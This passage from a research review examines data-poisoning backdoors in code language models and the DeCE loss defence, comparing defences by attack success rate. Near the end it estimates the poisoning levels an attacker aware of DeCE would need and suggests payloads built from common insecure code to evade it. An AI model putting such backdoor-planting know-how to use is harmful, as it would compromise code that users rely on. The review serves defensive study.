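The attack's success also depended on the trigger. On Bugs2Fix, the slowed CodeT5 had an ASR of 0.2% with the function name, 82% with misleading variable names and 93% with an added statement. CodeT5p's ASRs were in the same order, at 4%, 61% and 96%. In the earlier runs with only 0.1% poisoning, both models also had the lowest ASR with the function name and the highest with the added statement. Slower training and less poisoning thus both worked best against the function-name trigger, as one would expect if training ended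 before the models had learned it in both cases.

Choosing a learning rate was also difficult in AI agents. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with seven combinations of backdoors at a range of rates. The backdoor didn't form reliably when the rate was too low, and the model's ordinary performance collapsed when it was too high. No single rate worked for all seven combinations. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so the study doesn't test whether models learn a backdoor later when poisoned examples are rare, but it also suggests that a rate chosen for one attack may fail against another.

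### How DeCE changes the loss

Deceptive Cross-Entropy (DeCE), Yang and colleagues' own defence, changes the loss rather than the length or speed of training. It modifies both the target and the prediction before comparing them.

The first change is label smoothing. DeCE takes a small share ε from the correct token's target of 1 and spreads it over the vocabulary of V tokens:

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V.

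With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the correct token has a target probability of about 0.9 and every other token has a target of 0.000002. Training therefore doesn't push the model to give any token a probability of 1.

The second change is to mix the model's prediction p with the smoothed target. The share of the real prediction in the mixture is α, a number slightly below 1, raised to the power of the current epoch:

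p′ = α^epoch · p + (1 − α^epoch) · y′.

The loss is then the usual cross-entropy, computed with y′ and p′ in place of y and p:

loss = −(1/T) Σ y′ ln p′,

where the sum runs over the T positions in the target and all tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose that, in epoch 10, the model gives "or" a probability of 0.001 at the end of the password condition in a poisoned login function. With α = 0.99, the model's real prediction has a weight of 0.904 and the target has a weight of 0.096. If we ignore smoothing, the mixed probability is 0.904 × 0.001 + 0.096, or about 0.097, so the loss on "or" is 2.3 instead of 6.9. The mixture makes the model look much closer to the target than it is, which explains the word "deceptive".

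Yang and colleagues justify the design by a bound on the gradient. As the probability of a poisoned token approaches zero, their gradient approaches α^epoch / (1 − α^epoch) in size, whereas for cross-entropy it grows without limit. With α = 0.99, the bound is 99 in epoch 1, 9.5 in epoch 10 and 4.5 in epoch 20. But this is again the derivative with respect to the probability, and cross-entropy's gradient on the raw score never exceeds 1 anyway. Carrying DeCE's derivative through the softmax gives a signal of

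(1 − p) × a·p / (a·p + 1 − a), where a = α^epoch.

The first factor is the residual, which is the only factor under cross-entropy. The second is a gate between 0 and 1 that falls toward 0 as the token becomes less probable. The table gives the size of the signal for α = 0.99. It leaves out smoothing, which mainly affects tokens the model already predicts confidently.

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 10 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
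|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

With cross-entropy, the model learns most from the tokens it finds least likely, whereas with DeCE it almost ignores them. Under DeCE, a token gets half the gradient it would get under cross-entropy when the model gives it a probability of 1% in epoch 1, 11% in epoch 10 and 22% in epoch 20. As training goes on, the model must therefore find a token more likely before it learns much from it.

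DeCE is therefore mildest in the first epochs, when the backdoor formed on Lyra under cross-entropy. In epoch 3, the gate is half open when the model gives the target token a probability of about 3%. For DeCE to have held the backdoor back at that stage, the probability of the payload's first token must have started well below 3%. On Bugs2Fix, where training lasts only two epochs, the probability at which the gate is half open never rises above about 2%.

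### DeCE against other losses and filters

Yang and colleagues compared DeCE with the slowed training described above and with three other defences. Generalised cross-entropy also weakens the signal from improbable tokens. In-trust loss adjusts how much each label influences training. Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) searches the training set for suspiciously influential words, removes the samples containing them and retrains the model. The table gives clean BLEU followed by ASR. The trigger is three stray words on Lyra and Pisces, and an added statement on Bugs2Fix.

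| Training method | CodeT5, Lyra | CodeT5, Bugs2Fix | CodeGen, Pisces | CodeBERT, Lyra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.6, 99% | 71.5, 99% | 62.9, 93% | 56.0, 57% |
| Slowed training | 67.5, 0.6% | 73.0, 93% | 62.2, 66% | 33.1, 0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 58.7, 0% | 71.1, 91% | 61.0, 4% | 58.4, 0% |
| In-trust loss | 75.8, 99% | 72.0, 99% | 62.9, 93% | 40.5, 9% |
| BKI filter | 75.0, 96% | 72.3, 82% | 61.5, 62% | 59.2, 94% |
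| DeCE | 70.3, 0% | 73.5, 0.05% | 62.3, 0% | 59.4, 0% |

DeCE suppressed the backdoor in all 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three triggers per dataset. ASR was zero in 43 of them and 0.05% in the other two. BLEU was lower than in the undefended model in 25 combinations and higher in 20, and the largest drop was 3.7 points. Most of these differences mean little, since changing the seed could move BLEU by several points.

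CodeT5 is a possible exception. With one stray word on Lyra, its BLEU fell from 74.7 to 71.7, but its CodeBLEU, which also accounts for the code's syntax and meaning, fell further, from 80.0 to 73.6. Some of the loss may be in the structure of the code, which BLEU measures poorly.

Generalised cross-entropy was the closest competitor, but it failed against the added statement in both CodeT5 and CodeT5p. The shape of its gate may be one reason. If the gate is the square root of the probability, it stays more open than DeCE's for any token with a probability below about 1 in 10,000, even in DeCE's first epoch. An infinite loop at the start of a repaired function could well begin with a probability that low. This explanation depends on the exact setting, because with a power higher than one half, the gate would be more open than DeCE's only at much lower probabilities.

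In-trust loss left CodeT5's ASR above 97% in all nine of its combinations. On Lyra, it lowered CodeBERT's ASR only when BLEU also fell by about 14 points or more. BKI was erratic. It reduced CodeGen's ASR from 98% to zero with the function name on Bugs2Fix but raised CodeBERT's from 57% to 94% on Lyra. Yang and colleagues explain that when a filter mistakenly removes clean samples, the share of poison in the remaining data increases.

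Filters also work poorly when very few samples are poisoned. Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a common filter that looks for training samples whose internal representations stand out. It caught none of the 20 poisoned samples in their dataset of 454,451. A loss function has the advantage of not needing to identify the poisoned samples.

A filter designed for code does better than BKI. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) presents KillBadCode, which uses a simple statistical model of code to find tokens whose removal makes a program look more natural, then discards the samples that contain them. It greatly reduced the success of attacks on CodeBERT in several tasks, with almost no effect on clean performance. It relies on the trigger being out of place, so it would work whichever pattern the model learned first. Yang and colleagues did not include KillBadCode in their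 comparison.

The researchers also tested two defences that clean up the input after training. ONION deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context. It lowered CodeT5's ASR on Lyra from 97% to 32% when the trigger was one stray word, but barely changed it when the trigger was three. Paraphrasing the description with GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered the ASR to between 7% and 10% but cut CodeT5's BLEU to about 43. The researchers suggest combining these methods with DeCE, but their results don't support that. DeCE had already reduced ASR to zero, and adding ONION lowered CodeT5's BLEU from 71.7 to 66.4 with the one-word trigger.

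### Larger models and datasets

DeCE worked equally well on the three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. On Lyra, it cut their ASR from 90–99.5% to zero with every trigger, and their BLEU never fell by more than 0.9 points.

On *CodeHarmony*, some backdoor behaviour remained after training with DeCE. The three models had an ASR between 0% and 2.8%, depending on the test set, compared with 32% to 99% without DeCE. Their performance on clean inputs changed little. With DeCE, CodeLlama solved 32% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, nearly as many as after clean training.

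It is unclear how strong this attack was, because the paper gives conflicting poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%, which would mean 158, 790 or 1,580 poisoned samples. At 10%, this would be the heaviest poisoning that DeCE has withstood, but at 1% the experiment would add much less to the results on Lyra.

### Choosing α without seeing the backdoor

Yang and colleagues recommend an α between 0.985 and 0.995 and an ε of 0.05 or 0.1. In their tests on Lyra, raising α increased both BLEU and ASR. A defender can measure only BLEU, so tuning α for the best clean performance would push it towards 1, where there is no mixing and therefore no protection.

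The right α also depends on the number of training epochs. DeCE tightens once per epoch, but an epoch on Bugs2Fix has 29 times as many steps as one on Lyra. With α = 0.99, a model trained for two long epochs gets much weaker protection than one trained for twenty short ones, even if the two-epoch model takes more steps in total. Linking the schedule to steps or samples seen would remove the dependence on epoch length.

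BLEU fell to zero when ε was set to zero. The researchers attribute this to vanishing gradients, but the formula doesn't predict such a collapse, since a token with a probability of 0.5 still has a signal of 0.41 in epoch 10 without smoothing. A numerical error seems at least as likely, because multiplying a target of 0 by the logarithm of a probability that the computer has rounded to 0 gives an undefined result.

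### Attackers who know about DeCE

Yang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about DeCE and adds more poisoned samples to disrupt the early phase, which raises the risk of discovery. They did not test this attack, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much poison it might take.

When a model that doesn't yet use "bb" gives "or" a small probability p at the end of the login query, each poisoned sample raises the score of "or" by roughly p times the published bound under DeCE, and each clean sample lowers it by roughly p. The payload therefore becomes more likely only while the bound is larger than the number of clean samples per poisoned sample. At 5% poisoning there are 19 clean samples per poisoned one, and the bound drops below 19 after epoch 5. At 20% there are 4, and the bound is still 4.5 in epoch 20.

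So an attacker who poisoned a fifth of Lyra, or 320 samples, could keep the push upwards for the whole run. The attack might still fail, because the push is very weak when p is tiny. The calculation also leaves out what happens once the model starts to use the trigger. Still, it suggests that tests at 10%, 20% and 30% would be more informative than further tests at 5%.

A subtler attack would use a payload to which the model already assigns a relatively high probability. In the first epoch, DeCE has little effect on a token with a probability of 0.1, reducing its signal only from 0.90 to 0.82. DeCE can easily suppress always-true conditions and infinite loops because they are rare in good code. But outdated encryption functions and missing input checks are common in public repositories, and a pretrained model might give them a probability of 0.1 or more from the start. Payloads built from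 common code also worked best for Aghakhani and colleagues, so an attacker would probably prefer them anyway.

### An independent test and later defences

The closest thing to an independent test of DeCE is a study of backdoors that nobody planted. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched code models trained on clean data for "natural" triggers, variable or function names that push the model towards a particular wrong output. One trigger, for code search, was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". The word "filename" was strongly associated with the target in the training data, and removing it weakened the trigger.

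They then retrained the models with several defences and tried the same triggers again. DeCE gave no consistent protection. In defect detection, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 37.7% to 47.1% for CodeBERT and from 6.4% to 11.6% for CodeT5. In code summarisation and repair, ASR rose in three cases and fell in three. The triggers became less effective in code search. Clean scores mostly stayed level or improved, which is independent evidence that DeCE preserves performance on clean inputs.

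These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues. Natural triggers come from associations throughout the clean data, so the model learns them as part of the ordinary task, and a loss that favours common patterns wouldn't be expected to remove them. Some of the changes may also be accidental, because Chen and colleagues found the triggers in one trained model and tried them on another.

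The same researchers varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and five other training settings for CodeBERT on defect detection. The ASR of the natural trigger stayed at around 40% in every case. So shorter or slower training doesn't seem to help against associations that most of the data supports, though it sometimes helped a great deal against a trigger planted in a few samples.

Most other recent defences don't use the learning order. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes defences for code generation models as underexplored and proposes a scanner that looks for poisoning in a trained model's output. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) cites DeCE as the training-time approach, but its own method intervenes while the model is generating code. The method is designed for Verilog, a language for designing computer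 chips, where flaws are hard to patch once the chip is made.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a training-time defence for code generation against customers who submit harmful fine-tuning data that makes a model stop refusing to write malicious code. The researchers found that the model's internal states still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after its refusals had broken down. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, so the study doesn't test whether a model learns a rare trigger late.

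### What DeCE's success implies about the order

DeCE could succeed whether a model ordinarily learns the clean task or the backdoor first, so its success doesn't show that the backdoor comes second. Suppose a model trained with cross-entropy learned to write "or 1=1" within 20 steps, before it had learned anything about Lyra's database functions. If "or" started with a probability of 0.0001, DeCE would reduce its first training signal from almost 1 to about 0.01, and the backdoor might never form. The final scores would look like those Yang and colleagues report. Slowed training is a better test of the order, because it weakens the signal from clean and poisoned samples alike.

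Training classifiers with DeCE could better test whether models learn clean patterns before poisoned ones. A classifier with two labels starts by giving the attacker's label a probability of about 0.5, and at that level DeCE hardly reduces the training signal. DeCE therefore could not stop the model from learning the trigger if it did so immediately. If the model learned the clean task first, the probability it gives the attacker's label on poisoned samples would become very low, and DeCE could then keep it low.

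Yang and colleagues tested classifiers that detect badly designed code and comments that admit to a shortcut. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR was between 58% and nearly 100% under ordinary training and exactly zero in every case with DeCE. Taken at face value, the zeros are good evidence that these classifiers learned the clean task first, but they are surprising because the classifiers for badly designed code were wrong on about 15% of ordinary inputs, and some of those mistakes should produce the attacker's label by accident. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports such accidental successes even in models trained on clean data. Training curves for these classifiers, with a clean model's mistakes as a baseline, would show whether they learned the clean task first.

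DeCE also doesn't distinguish rare code that is malicious from rare code that is useful. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own code, and 5% of the samples call an in-house function that logs every access to customer records. The function wasn't in the model's earlier training data, so the model gives its name a probability of 0.001. DeCE weakens the training signal for that name just as it does for "or 1=1", and the finished model may never call the function. Companies often fine-tune a model to teach it unfamiliar code like this.

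The loss would hardly lower BLEU, because a few tokens in 5% of the samples make up a tiny part of the test set. The harmless control proposed for Lyra would measure it directly. If a model trained with DeCE also fails to write the fixed comment after "cc", the defence removes rare patterns in general. Researchers could repeat the test with 160, 320 and 640 samples containing the comment to find how common a legitimate pattern must be for a model trained with DeCE to learn it.
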